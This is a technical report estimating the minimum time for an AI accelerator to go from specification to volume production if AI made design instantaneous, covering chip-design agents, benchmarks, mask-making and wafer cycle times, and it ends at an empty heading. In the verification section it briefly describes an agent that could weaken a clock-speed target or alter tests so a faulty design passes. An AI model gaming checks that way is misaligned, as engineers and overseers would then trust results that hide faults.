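# How fast a chip could go from specification to volume production if design took no time

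## The path from a chip specification to volume production

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the matrix arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Most firms that design such chips send the finished design to a foundry, a contract manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC. *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that designed a processor, puts the usual time to bring a leading-edge design to market at 18 to 36 months. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) gave 18 to 24 months from the start of a project to chips installed in a data centre.

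Some of that time goes into design, which is work on information, and the rest goes into making and testing physical objects. AI systems might one day do the design work almost instantly, but making masks, processing wafers and running stress tests would still take time. How soon could a new accelerator reach volume production if its design took no time?

How quickly a chip could reach volume production if design took no time matters to theories of how AI might speed up its own development. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists better chip designs for existing manufacturing processes among the feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. He calls the time for one trip around such a loop its generation time. In his model, if the generation time has a minimum above zero, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain from each trip,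 though it can still grow faster than exponentially. Manufacturing and testing account for part of that minimum in the chip loop.

A floor is a lower bound, and a lower bound differs from an average schedule. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, writes the average roughly like this:

expected delivery time = expected first-pass time + the sum, over each kind of rework, of (its probability × the delay it adds)

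The lower bound drops the second term and replaces the expected first-pass time with the shortest possible one. The second term matters a good deal for real chips. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) reports that the first version back from the factory rarely goes into production. The bound is therefore a poor forecast, but it can rule out claims that the chips could come sooner. Better verification would bring the average down towards the bound by making rework rarer, but it would not change the bound.

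### From specification to tape-out

The path begins with a specification, which fixes what the chip must do and limits its power use, silicon area and cost. The accompanying architecture is a block diagram that allots area and data bandwidth to each part of the chip. *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture*, by Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff, points out that designers also have to choose the foundry and manufacturing process early, because each library of ready-made circuit cells is specific to one process at one foundry.

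Logic designers turn the architecture into register-transfer-level code (RTL), which describes how data moves between the chip's storage elements on each clock tick. Wong and colleagues estimate that in most modern designs, only 20 to 30 per cent of the RTL is custom work and the rest consists of licensed blocks.

Verification engineers then check the code against the specification. They simulate it on millions of generated inputs, and for selected parts they prove mathematically that a property holds in every case. Verification can take up to 70 per cent of a project's effort. Once no serious bugs remain open, the team freezes the RTL so that layout can start from a stable base. Meanwhile, software teams load the same code onto emulators, which are banks of reprogrammable chips that imitate the design at low speed. This lets them write firmware and drivers before any real chip exists. If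 design took no time, they would have only the manufacturing time for this work.

Physical layout converts the RTL into a network of logic gates, places every gate on the die (the rectangle of silicon that becomes one chip) and routes the wires between them. Final checks, known as signoff, confirm that signals arrive on time, that enough power reaches every part and that the layout meets the foundry's rules. The result is a file containing the geometric shapes for each layer of the chip.

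Tape-out is when the designers hand the final design file to the manufacturer. A die tape-out covers only the silicon, while a package tape-out covers the whole assembled device. Ning and colleagues use "tapeout phase" more broadly to include gate synthesis and layout, so their estimates for that phase measure design work, not the handover.

Instant design means that everything from the specification to this handover takes no time. Wang distinguishes three kinds of time in a hardware project: the time to construct a candidate design, to establish that it is acceptable, and to make a physical commitment or observe its results. Instant design reduces the first two to zero and leaves the third unchanged.

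The time saved depends on how much of the schedule design work takes up. In Wang's illustration of a chip that goes all the way to a qualified die, design, verification and physical checks take 70 per cent of the elapsed time, manufacture takes 20 per cent, and testing and qualification take 10 per cent. Wang made up these shares to show the method; they are not industry averages. With this split, instant design would cut the project to about 30 per cent of its former length, and better design tools could not shorten it further. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

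### From masks to volume

After tape-out, the foundry corrects the layout for the way light distorts fine patterns, so the shapes on a mask differ from the shapes it will print. Mask-writing machines then draw the corrected patterns onto plates, and inspection tools check the plates for defects. The finished mask set includes at least one mask for each layer, and the factory cannot print a layer without it.

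Wafer processing builds many copies of the die at once on a disc of silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes the basic round, in which machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, expose it through a mask, develop it, and etch away the material that the developed film leaves bare. Other steps deposit new material, implant atoms that change the silicon's electrical behaviour, or polish the surface flat. Repeated rounds form the transistors, and further rounds then add the metal wiring that connects them, up to 19 layers of it in a high-performance AI processor according to Wong and colleagues. Each layer rests on the one beneath, so a foundry cannot finish a wafer sooner by using more machines to work on different layers at the same time.

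A wafer's cycle time is the calendar time from its start to its completion. Some of that time is spent waiting, because many customers' wafers share the same machines. Raw process time is the cycle time minus the waiting. For a fee, a foundry will move one batch, called a priority lot or hot lot, ahead of the others at each machine.

The finished wafer goes to packaging, where machines cut it into dies and only those that pass testing are used. In an AI accelerator, the logic die sits next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base that carries signals between them. Nvidia's H100, for instance, has one processor die and six memory stacks. Packaging brings together parts from separate supply lines, so Ning and colleagues model total fabrication time as the time of whichever die arrives last. This matters more as designs use more dies. AMD's MI455X combines 12 logic dies from two manufacturing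 processes, along with its memory.

In production test, automatic testers apply thousands of stored input patterns to every chip to sort good units from bad. Units that pass can go to customers or into further trials. A pass means that the factory made the chip as designed, but the design itself may still contain errors.

During bring-up, engineers power on first silicon (the first working samples of a new design), look for faults, work around them in firmware where they can, and get real software to run. The result is either a design fit to sell or a list of faults that require a new stepping, a numbered revision of the chip. According to Wong and colleagues, a minor stepping, from A0 to A1, typically changes a few masks for the metal wiring, while a major one, from A0 to B0, usually needs a full new set of masks. Wafers must go through at least part of the factory again for either kind.

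Qualification exposes samples to stresses such as heat and humidity to show that the product will last in use. It requires packaged chips of the version the firm plans to sell, and the firm uses the results to decide whether to release that version. Wang warns against treating these three activities as one, because success in one is no evidence of success in the others. A chip can pass production test and still fail to run its software, or it can run its software and wear out too soon.

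In the ramp that follows, the foundry starts wafers in quantity and works to raise the yield, the share of dies that function.

### The two ends of the clock

The schedule starts when the specification is frozen, well before the RTL freeze. It excludes the market research and budget approvals that precede a real project. It also assumes a more precise specification than many real projects have. In Wang's example, an instruction to "preserve throughput" could mean one transfer on every clock cycle or only an average rate under bursty traffic. An AI system could build and verify the wrong version very quickly. Even with design time at zero, any hours that people spend resolving such ambiguities after the freeze would lengthen the schedule.

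The clock stops at volume production, defined as the first month in which 10,000 production-grade packaged accelerators leave the line. That is enough to rule out engineering samples, yet small by the standards of a foundry. Ning and colleagues give the production time of an order as

production time = wafers needed ÷ wafers the foundry makes per unit of time + the factory's fixed latency

The largest die that a lithography machine can expose measures 26 by 33 millimetres. By area alone, 10,000 dies of this size fill about 120 wafers. Edge losses, defects and designs with two or more large dies could raise that to several hundred, still far fewer than the 97,000 wafers a month that Ning and colleagues estimate for 5-nanometre production. The first term therefore adds little time for any firm with a reasonable allotment of capacity, and most of the time comes from the second, which is how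 long any wafer takes to get through production. The first term would matter more for an order of millions of chips.

Sound estimates of how long a chip takes can differ widely just because they stop at different points. An estimate that stops at first silicon includes only making the masks, one trip through the wafer factory and packaging a few samples. Stopping at qualified samples adds bring-up and the stress tests. Stopping at volume production adds a second trip through the factory and the packaging line, for the wafers that become products, unless the firm starts those wafers at risk, before anyone has shown that first silicon works. An estimate that runs to installed machines would also include boards, racks and power. Meta (2026) says that its newest accelerators fit into its existing racks, which saves time at that stage.

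### Assumptions and the three bounds

Three assumptions limit the bound to the time a single chip takes to pass through the existing industry. First, the manufacturing process is already in production, which means that the foundry has issued a complete design kit for it. A new process would add a much longer delay. Intel's customers had an early kit for its 18A process by September 2022, but Intel didn't release the production version until July 2024, according to Wong and colleagues. Second, nobody builds a new factory, since construction alone takes three to four years according to Ning and colleagues. Third, the firm has reserved wafer, memory and packaging capacity in advance, so its chip doesn't have to queue to enter the factory. Ning and colleagues treat this queue as a separate item, equal to the wafers ahead in line divided by the rate of production, and also set it to zero for their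 most optimistic estimates.

Instant design would not reduce how long chips wait between machines in the factory. Three versions of the lower bound differ in how much of that waiting remains and how much of the testing can overlap with other work.

| Bound | Waiting between machines | Order of work after tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| Current-practice | Ordinary queues | Usual sequence |
| Expedited | Shortened by priority lots | At-risk starts and overlapping tests |
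| Physical | None, only raw process time | Only tests that no firm could leave out |

All three bounds assume that design takes no time and that the first stepping is good enough to sell. Getting from the current-practice bound to the expedited bound mostly takes more money and a greater willingness to accept risk, using the equipment factories have today. In *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, Negele studied the period from tape-out to mass production on existing processes and concluded that firms could probably shorten it further if they spent more than now makes commercial sense. To reach the physical bound, a foundry would have to keep every machine idle and ready for one customer's batch, so this bound is a theoretical limit rather than a practical target.

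### Latency and cadence

All three bounds are on latency, the time one chip takes to go from specification to volume production. Firms advertise cadence, the interval between launches, which can be shorter than latency because a firm can start a new chip long before it finishes the last.

Coverage of Meta's in-house accelerators shows how easily readers can confuse the time between chip releases with the time it takes to develop a chip. Meta has announced four generations for deployment within about two years. Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference* described this as a six-month release cadence, while The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs* wrote of a six-month development cycle per generation, which sounds like the time needed to develop each chip. In a technical post about chip development in general, Meta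 says hardware often reaches production two years after its designers guessed what future workloads would be. If Meta's own chips take that long, a launch every six months requires four programmes under way at once.

Google's early TPUs offer firmer evidence. Grunewald and Phenicie cite published figures showing that the second generation was deployed 27 months after the first, and that the next two each followed after another 15 months. They caution that the design periods may have overlapped. Jouppi (2025) confirms in *Architectures for the AI Era* that they did. In late 2014, while the first TPU was still in the factory, Google's team decided to build the second, which must therefore have taken more than 27 months from decision to deployment. Jouppi also recalls that the team could make only limited changes to the logic for the third generation because most of its members were busy with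 bring-up of the second.

Latency is the figure that matters for the kind of feedback loop Ord describes. A design advance made today must wait for the next specification and then pass through every later stage. More frequent launches shorten the wait for a specification but not the time spent in the factory and the test laboratory.

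## Experiments with AI chip design: how close design and verification are to instant

AI agents have taken small digital circuits from a written request to a finished layout in hours or days. The largest of these circuits would cover less than a hundredth of a big AI accelerator die, and none of the published reports describes a manufactured chip. Instant design is therefore an assumption about future systems. Experiments with today's agents show which parts of the work they already do quickly and which might stay slow even for much better agents.

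### Complete designs by AI agents

*Design Conductor* describes an agent, built by the company Verkor on top of existing language models, that designed a processor core in 12 hours. The team gave it a 219-word list of requirements, the manuals for the open RISC-V instruction set, and Spike, a program that imitates a correct RISC-V processor. The agent wrote and reviewed a design proposal, then wrote the code and tests for each module. It ran the same software on its design and on Spike and looked for differences. It traced one difference to a fault where the processor still ran instructions it should have discarded after a jump. Once the tests passed, the agent revised the code and repeated the layout to raise the clock speed, which reached 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz target.

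The core covers only 2,809 square micrometres without its caches, so by area about 300,000 copies would fit on the largest die a lithography machine can expose. No foundry could have made it from that layout, because the agent used ASAP7, an academic design kit for a hypothetical 7-nanometre process. RISC-V cores are also a common exercise with many public examples. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that some people in the industry suspected the language models had seen such cores in training, but rejects the objection as specious.

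Their next project was harder to explain that way because the team knew of no existing hardware for the same task. The new version of the agent, using models released in April 2026, spent about 80 hours on VerTQ, an accelerator for TurboQuant, a compression method Google had announced in March. People supplied about a page of instructions, the papers on the method and a software version to check against. The instructions fixed the clock speed and number formats and told the agent to leave out all error handling, which simplified the job. The agent laid the design out for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic users can rewire after manufacture. The team estimates that VerTQ would cover 5.7 square millimetres in a 16-nanometre TSMC process, about 1/150 of the area of the largest possible die.

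ChipOmni, an agent from a mainly Chinese academic group, got closer to a layout that a foundry could accept. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ChipOmni*, gave it a text specification for a RISC-V processor with memory and peripherals, and nobody intervened after that. Over 16 planning sessions, the agent resolved 12 recorded problems, including syntax errors in the start-up memory and a tool that timed out. Seven rounds of wire routing reduced layout-rule violations from 82,385 to zero. The design passed its final checks, but at a clock speed of only 25 MHz, and nobody has manufactured it.

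| System | Design | Effort | Human input | Target | Checks passed | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design Conductor | RISC-V core | 12 hours | 219-word requirements | ASAP7, academic 7 nm kit | Agreement with Spike on test programs; timing at 1.48 GHz | None reported |
| Design Conductor 2.0 | VerTQ accelerator | 80 hours | About a page of instructions, papers, reference software | FPGA at 125 MHz | Module tests; short simulation with a small language model | None reported |
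| ChipOmni | RISC-V processor with memory and peripherals | 16 planning sessions | Text specification | Open-source layout flow at 25 MHz | Timing, layout rules, match between layout and circuit | None |

Other projects relied on people throughout. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals for each stage, suggested features such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents' recorded work included 115 simulations and 40 FPGA layouts, but only four runs on a physical board. Even for Design Conductor 2.0, Krishna and colleagues name human review as the main bottleneck. The only remedy they have found is to have the designers think through the main limits on power, speed and area before the agent starts.

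As early as 2023, *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* described a method that took under five hours to learn a processor's logic from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The processor could run Linux and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX, a chip from the early 1990s. The paper compares the five-hour run with about 5,000 hours of human work for an equivalent design, a thousandfold saving in labour. The saving in calendar time is smaller, since ten engineers could do that work in about three months.

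QiMeng, a project led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, aims to automate the design of whole processors and their basic software. By 2025, its researchers had working components for jobs such as writing hardware code and tuning operating systems, but had not yet joined them into one system (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, *QiMeng*, 2025).

Nvidia has reported using AI for a narrower task, moving a library of ready-made circuit cells to a new process. This took one night, where it had previously taken eight engineers ten months. But on a process already in production, the library normally exists before anyone writes the specification, so this saving would not shorten the time from specification to volume production.

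AI has been used for at least one step in designing real chips. In *The Dawn of Agentic EDA*, Zang, Song and colleagues (2025) note that industrial chips have taped out with help from systems such as AlphaChip, which uses reinforcement learning to place blocks on the die. They also wrote that no agent based on a language model had yet taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without human help. None of the three 2026 designs in the table is a counterexample.

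### Tests on the path from logic to layout

Benchmarks give a better idea of how often agents fail than a successful demonstration does. Several groups published benchmarks in 2026 for the stages between logic and layout. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) has 353 tasks in physical layout. FluxBench, which Deng and colleagues introduced in *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*, covers the path from hardware code to the final layout file.

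The most detailed results come from *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents with commercial layout tools on TSMC's 28-nanometre process. The first tests covered single steps, such as writing the commands that set timing margins. On one of the two layout tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 18.9 per cent of these right at the first attempt. It got 80.0 per cent right inside a framework that divided the work among specialised agents and gave them written know-how from experienced engineers. Many of the unaided model's mistakes were wrong parameters or syntax errors. Li and colleagues attribute these to a shortage of public material on proprietary tools, which better documentation could fix without a more capable model.

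They then had the framework lay out ten complete circuits. Six met their timing targets with no layout-rule violations. The biggest, an accelerator with about 1.5 million cells, ended with 85 violations, and a processor core half that size had 125. The framework also could not check whether the layout matched the intended circuit, so even the six clean layouts would have needed more work before a foundry could use them. By comparison, Zang and colleagues note that the largest chips now have more than a hundred billion transistors.

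Part of the difficulty is that a problem found in one stage may need to be fixed in another. If signals arrive too late in the finished layout, the remedy may be to rewrite the original code rather than adjust the layout tool. *CLOSER-Bench* (2026) measures whether agents can work across stages on a limited budget. In its ten-task pilot, three agents all repaired a fault in one part of a bus interface. On a matching task that required them to complete the verification, one agent did better than the other two.

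Language models improve quickly, so these scores may soon be out of date. The scores still show that a good result on one step is weak evidence about a whole chip, where thousands of steps must all succeed.

### Why vendors' speed-ups do not multiply

Cadence and Synopsys, two of the main suppliers of chip-design software, advertise much larger gains than they are likely to deliver across a whole project. Wang collects their claims in *Between Spark and Silicon*. Cadence reports up to 10 times higher productivity on selected design and verification work, and says that one RTL validation loop went from five weeks to less than a day. Synopsys reports that it reached validated RTL up to 50 times faster in one demonstration.

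Multiplying 10 by 50 gives 500, which would turn an 18-month project into about one day. The multiplication is wrong because each factor applies only to its own part of the work, so Amdahl's law limits the overall gain. For tasks done one after another, the law gives

whole-project speed-up = 1 ÷ the sum, over all tasks, of (the task's share of the original time ÷ its speed-up)

Suppose writing RTL takes 20 per cent of a project and becomes 50 times faster, verification takes 30 per cent and becomes 10 times faster, and the other half does not change. These shares are invented for the example. The project then takes 0.4 + 3 + 50 = 53.4 per cent of its former time, which is less than twice as fast.

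The claims may also overlap, since both companies include RTL checking. Productivity is output per engineer, so a firm can use a gain to employ fewer engineers instead of finishing sooner. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026), a survey of 115 systems, finds that even the gains in research papers cannot be compared reliably, because the studies use different models, tools and budgets.

### Does verification become the bottleneck?

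If agents can write designs much faster than anyone can check them, most of the remaining time will go into verification. Wang expresses this as a queue. The checking machines fall behind once

designs submitted per day × average checking time in days ÷ number of machines

reaches 1. An agent that submits 100 designs a day, each needing six hours of checks, would keep 25 machines busy around the clock. If it produced designs faster still, the queue would only get longer.

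A firm can add capacity by buying more machines, but making sure that the checks catch errors is harder. When one agent writes both the design and its tests, a single misreading of the specification can make both wrong in the same way. Wang gives the example of a buffer that passes data between two circuits. An agent changes the buffer to speed up a control signal but does not add enough storage, so the buffer may accept an item just as the receiving circuit pauses, and then lose it. A test in which the receiving circuit never pauses would miss the fault.

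Agents still appear to write weak checks. In one trial on 83 designs, ChipOmni wrote assertions (rules that a correct design must always obey) that caught 18.3 per cent of the defects researchers had planted, compared with 10.2 per cent for the underlying language model alone. Thorough verification is also resource-intensive. According to Krishna and colleagues, it was among the most resource-intensive parts of their agent's work, along with getting designs to meet their timing targets. The agent needed roughly nine hours for a unit that adds and subtracts numbers, mainly because it checked the unit on 918,000 test cases.

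A superhuman designer could also be a superhuman verifier, writing stronger assertions, finding proofs that today's tools miss and tracing a failure to its cause immediately. Wang accepts that this could speed up much of verification, but he says somebody must still judge the result against a standard that the agent cannot change. Otherwise the agent could "fix" a timing failure by lowering the required clock speed, or change a test until a faulty design passed.

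The reply mostly succeeds for a lower bound. People now spend months planning tests, writing them and investigating failures, and nothing physical prevents an AI system from doing all of that in minutes. Keeping the standard out of the agent's reach requires setting access rights, which need not take long. So the weakness of today's verifiers is a reason to doubt that instant design will come soon, but it does not show that verification must always be slow. However, even a perfect verifier would have to wait for its tools to run.

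### The time that would remain

Run times vary widely between tools. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) notes that checking whether two circuits are equivalent can take seconds, while layout runs take hours. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026), a benchmark for the last stages of layout, allows 30 minutes for each run of the layout tools, which is practical only because its circuits are small. Simulation was already a constraint for VerTQ, because with few servers available the agent could test the design on only 64 tokens of text at a time. Krishna and colleagues suggest that an emulator or a server farm would have allowed tests with 32,000.

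More machines can run more tests at once, but they do little to shorten the longest test, because each clock cycle depends on the one before it. Suppose an accelerator runs at 1.5 GHz and an emulator imitates it at one million cycles a second, a plausible speed for a large design. One second of chip time then takes 25 minutes on the emulator. A test that starts the system and runs a real AI workload for a minute of chip time takes about 25 hours.

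The table applies this reasoning to the rest of the work. Its run times are assumptions about a full-size accelerator, not measurements. The other assumptions are that the firm has plenty of computers and software licences, and that the AI system makes every decision instantly.

| Work | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Long software tests on emulators | 2 rounds of 1 day = 2 days | 10 rounds of 1 day = 10 days |
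| Placing the gates and routing the wires | 2 passes of 1.5 days = 3 days | 5 passes of 3 days = 15 days |
| Final timing, power and layout checks | 2 runs of 1 day = 2 days | 3 runs of 2 days = 6 days |
| Total, with emulation running alongside layout | 5 days | 21 days |

Design and verification would therefore still take roughly one to three weeks, less than 4 per cent of the usual 18 to 36 months. This time depends mostly on the number of passes. A designer good enough to get the layout right at the first attempt would need only a few days, and faster simulation or layout software could reduce this further. *Design Conductor* gives Verkor's own, much more cautious forecast that teams using such agents will tape out the most complex designs in three to six months, with human experts still guiding the work.

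The estimate leaves out mistakes in the specification. Design Conductor's requirements included a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction. Without it, the agent sometimes produced a significantly slower processor that would still have met every other requirement. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), a guide to using agents for analogue circuits, warns that agents take conditions literally, so any ambiguity leads to rework. It advises designers to replace phrases such as "a good ADC" (an analogue-to-digital converter) with a measurable threshold and the conditions for testing it.

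A capable AI system could find many gaps of this kind by asking questions before it begins and by running the customer's current software on an emulator. But it could not be sure which AI models customers will want to run when the chip goes on sale. Correcting such a mistake might add days if it is found before tape-out, but would require a new stepping if it is found afterward.

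## Process times for masks and wafers

After tape-out, processing the wafers for a leading-edge accelerator takes about four months at ordinary speed. The masks add only about two weeks, because the factory can print the lowest layers while the mask shop is still working on the upper ones. Faster computers shorten the calculations that come before mask-making, but they do little to speed up the machines that draw, inspect and repair masks or process wafers.

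### From layout file to finished mask

The foundry's software corrects the layout by simulating how each mask pattern will print and changing its shapes until the simulated print matches the intended circuit. The usual method, optical proximity correction, shifts the edges of the shapes the designers drew. Inverse lithography, a newer method, treats the mask as a grid of pixels and works backwards from the desired print. It allows a wider range of mask shapes but needs far more computing. Users told Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, that a single mask can occupy more than 10,000 processor cores for several days.

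The next step is data preparation. *From GDSII to Wafer* (2026) describes this step for quantum chips, but masks for ordinary chips go through much the same process. Software splits complicated polygons into rectangles and trapezoids that a mask-writing machine can draw, converts them into the machine's file format, and adds settings such as the exposure dose. The way the software splits the polygons affects how long the machine takes to draw them.

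The mask writer then draws the pattern on a coated plate with electron beams, and the mask shop develops and etches the plate. KLA, which makes inspection machines, describes the remaining steps for masks used with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest layers. The shop inspects the mask, repairs and cleans it, and inspects it again to check the repairs. It may then fit a pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps particles off the pattern, before a final inspection. The chip factory inspects the mask again when it arrives.

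### What faster computing can shorten

Optical correction has become much faster since foundries began to run it on graphics processors. Nvidia (2024) reported that its cuLitho software, tested with TSMC and Synopsys, ran correction 45 times faster for curved mask shapes and nearly 60 times faster for conventional ones. The claim that AI hardware makes lithography 40 to 60 times faster comes from these figures, which apply only to the calculations. As Wang points out, faster calculations do not make the factory any faster.

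Even for the calculations, the gain in calendar time may be smaller. Nvidia said that 350 of its H100 systems could replace 40,000 systems with ordinary processors. A foundry can use such a gain to finish sooner, run the same work on fewer machines, or do some of both. Two years later, describing TSMC's use of cuLitho, Nvidia (2026) claimed an improvement of 20 to 50 per cent in cost effectiveness or cycle time at the same cost of ownership. The two claims are compatible because the later one allows for the price of the graphics processors. A firm in a hurry could pay more for a larger gain.

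The speed-up also varies between parts of the calculation. Semiconductor Engineering reports speed-ups of up to 40 times for some functions, but just over 15 times for the total running time of one inverse-lithography procedure. Amdahl's law explains the difference. If 96 per cent of the original running time were sped up 40 times and the other 4 per cent did not change, the whole procedure would run about 15 times faster.

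Suppliers broadly agree on the remaining processing time. Semiconductor Engineering describes a run that used to take several days and now takes less than one. *Scaling Computational Lithography with GPUs & AI* (Buehler-Garcia, 2026), a presentation for Synopsys, shows weeks of work reduced to two days. Nvidia advertises overnight processing for masks that used to take two weeks. All three accounts come from firms that sell the technology or from their partners, so two days is a safer assumption for ordinary practice than one night.

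Suppose correction used to take 14 days and making the mask took another 12. Reducing correction to one day would halve the total, from 26 days to 13. Making correction another hundred times faster would save less than one more day.

### How long the machines take

The most useful public figures for the rest of mask-making come from surveys of mask makers by the eBeam Initiative, an industry group. Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey* reports results from ten mask makers for the year to mid-2017. Turnaround averaged nearly 12 days for a mask in the 7- and 10-nanometre generations, compared with 6 days at 28 nanometres. The eBeam Initiative (2018) found no progress at the leading edge a year later. Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey 2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results* gives an average of 11 days for the same generations.

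Drawing the pattern takes up little of this time. *2019 Mask makers' survey conducted by the eBeam Initiative* (Fujimura and Willis, 2019) reports an average of 8.64 hours on machines with a single electron beam. Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative Surveys Report Upbeat Photomask Market Outlook* gives an average of about 12 hours for newer multi-beam machines the following year. The average is longer on the newer machines because mask shops use them for the most complex patterns, some of which could take days to draw with a single beam.

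Data preparation took just over 21 hours in the 2017 survey. Adding 12 hours of writing gives about 33 hours, less than a day and a half out of nearly 12 days. The mask therefore spends more than ten days in other processing, in inspection and repair, or waiting for a machine.

Industry specialists now see inspection and repair as the main delay. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*, the lithographer Harry Levinson describes a lengthy cycle in which the mask shop finds possible defects, confirms that they are real, repairs them and confirms the repairs. Glen Scheid of the memory maker Micron adds that EUV masks take longer than others. For these masks, the shop must first map the defects in each blank plate so that it can avoid those it could not repair later. It can map a stock of blanks before tape-out, but it can inspect a pattern only after drawing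 it.

AI might still save time here. Inspection machines flag a huge number of defects, and Germain Fenger of Synopsys says mask shops need better ways to tell which ones would affect the finished wafer. Better judgement could avoid unnecessary repairs and prevent errors in data preparation, which respondents to the 2017 survey named as the leading cause of returned masks, at 28 per cent of the total.

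The turnaround figures are several years old. Since then, multi-beam machines have made mask writing less of a constraint, while the growing use of EUV has added masks that take longer to make. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, Christopher Progler of the mask maker Photronics says that his customers worry far more about delivery time than about cost.

Twelve days is therefore a reasonable estimate for one mask at ordinary speed, or 14 days with two days of correction. If priority at the mask shop halved the turnaround and correction took one day, the first mask would be ready in about a week. Machine time alone would be 54 hours, or just over two days, if writing took 12 hours, developing and etching another 12, three inspections 6 hours each, and repair and cleaning 12 more. The calculations for a single mask might add less than a day, for a total of about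 three days. The one-week and three-day estimates are based on assumed times rather than survey results.

### Why most of the masks are off the longest path

In the 2017 survey, the average mask set had 76 masks for the 7- and 10-nanometre generations, compared with 25 for processes of 130 nanometres and above. *ZettaLith* (Silverbrook, 2025), a design study for an unbuilt AI accelerator, allows two to three months from data preparation to a full mask set ready for production.

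That is much longer than the survey's 12 days because the survey gives the time for one mask, while Silverbrook's estimate covers all of them, and the masks have to share machines. For example, a shop might have one multi-beam writer that needs 12 hours for each of 80 masks. If the first mask is ready 14 days after tape-out and another follows every half day, the last is ready after about 54 days. Remaking a few defective masks could easily extend this to two months or more. With four writers in parallel and enough inspection machines to keep up, the full set would take about 24 days.

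The factory does not need the full set to begin. Because the transistors come before the wiring, it can start wafers as soon as it has the masks for the lowest layers. The other masks cause no delay as long as each one arrives before the wafers reach its layer. If the shop delivers them in order, the spare time for a given mask is

spare time = (the layer's position in the sequence − 1) × (days the factory takes per layer − days between mask deliveries)

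At ordinary speed, a factory takes about 1.5 days per layer. If a new mask arrives every half day, the spare time grows by one day per layer. The mask for layer 13 therefore arrives 12 days early, which is long enough to remake it if it fails. Only the first mask adds to the total time, by about two weeks.

Faster wafer processing leaves less time to recover from mistakes. If the factory takes 0.75 days per layer, the spare time reaches 12 days only at layer 49. If it takes less than half a day per layer, one mask writer can't keep up and the wafers wait for masks, although a second writer would solve that.

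EUV masks carry the greatest risk of a late replacement because they print the finest patterns, which are mostly in the transistors and the lowest wiring, where there is little spare time. Fujimura and Willis report that only 74 per cent of EUV masks were usable in the year to mid-2019, rising to about 91 per cent a year later. Even if each mask had a 91 per cent chance of success, a design with 20 EUV masks would have only a 15 per cent chance of getting them all right at the first attempt. A lower bound on the schedule assumes no remakes, but a real schedule should allow for at least one.

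### Wafer time as days per layer

Factories process most wafers in lots of 25, which travel from machine to machine in a sealed carrier. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis on wafer factories, describes hundreds of steps per lot, with random inspections in between that make the total time highly uncertain. Engineers therefore often estimate cycle time with a simple average:

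cycle time = number of mask layers × average days per layer

A mask layer here means one round of printing and processing with one mask, so a fine pattern that needs two masks counts as two layers. The 2017 average of 76 masks suggests about 80 layers for an advanced chip. Later processes have more layers of fine detail, but EUV can print some patterns in one pass instead of several, so 80 is still a reasonable round number.

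A common rule of thumb is 1 to 1.5 days per layer, so 80 layers take 80 to 120 days, or about 11 to 17 weeks.

Wang cites 2021 figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, which put the average cycle time at 12 weeks and the time for advanced processes at 14 to 20 weeks. For a chip with 80 layers, 14 to 20 weeks is 1.2 to 1.75 days per layer, so the 120-day example falls near the middle of the range. The figures are old and date from a worldwide chip shortage, when factories were unusually full, but they still suggest that the upper end of the rule of thumb fits a busy leading-edge factory better than the lower end.

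### Why wafers wait, and who pays for priority

Wafers spend most of those 120 days waiting, because a factory that keeps its expensive machines busy has to keep work in front of them. If lots arrived at perfectly regular intervals and every job took the same time, a machine could run almost constantly without a queue. In practice, machines break down, engineers stop them for maintenance, and lots arrive in bunches. A machine that stands idle for an hour cannot recover that hour later, so queues build up after every disturbance. In the simplest mathematical model, with one machine, random arrivals and random job lengths, the average wait is

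waiting time = processing time × the share of time the machine is busy ÷ the share of time it is idle

When a machine is busy half the time, each lot waits as long as its own processing takes. At 80 per cent, the wait is four times the processing time, and at 90 per cent it is nine times. Waits in real factories are shorter because several machines can share a queue and schedulers smooth the flow, but they still rise steeply as machines get busier.

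Even a priority lot has to wait for each machine to finish the lot inside it, and it loses time to transport and breakdowns. It could plausibly take half the ordinary cycle time, or 0.75 days per layer, which comes to 60 days for 80 layers. A range of 0.6 to 0.9 days per layer would give 48 to 72 days.

Moving one customer's lot forward delays others. If all lots need the same machine time and the factory never holds a machine idle for the priority lot, other customers together lose as many days as the priority customer saves. The delayed lots may then miss their due dates, which factories set by adding a target cycle time to the lot's release date.

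Speeding up one accelerator could delay other lots only slightly. A first month's production of 10,000 units might need 300 wafers, or 12 lots. Saving 60 days on each lot would add a total of 720 lot-days of waiting for other lots. Ning and colleagues estimate 5-nanometre production at 97,000 wafers a month, or roughly 3,900 lots. Spread over those lots, the added wait would be between four and five hours each.

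The real cost would be higher, because a foundry may keep machines free for an urgent lot or run a furnace only partly full. Priority also stops working when too many customers buy it. If half of all lots saved 60 days, the other half would take 180 days instead of 120. An AI company could therefore speed up a few designs this way, but the industry could not speed up all of its designs at once.

### Raw process time

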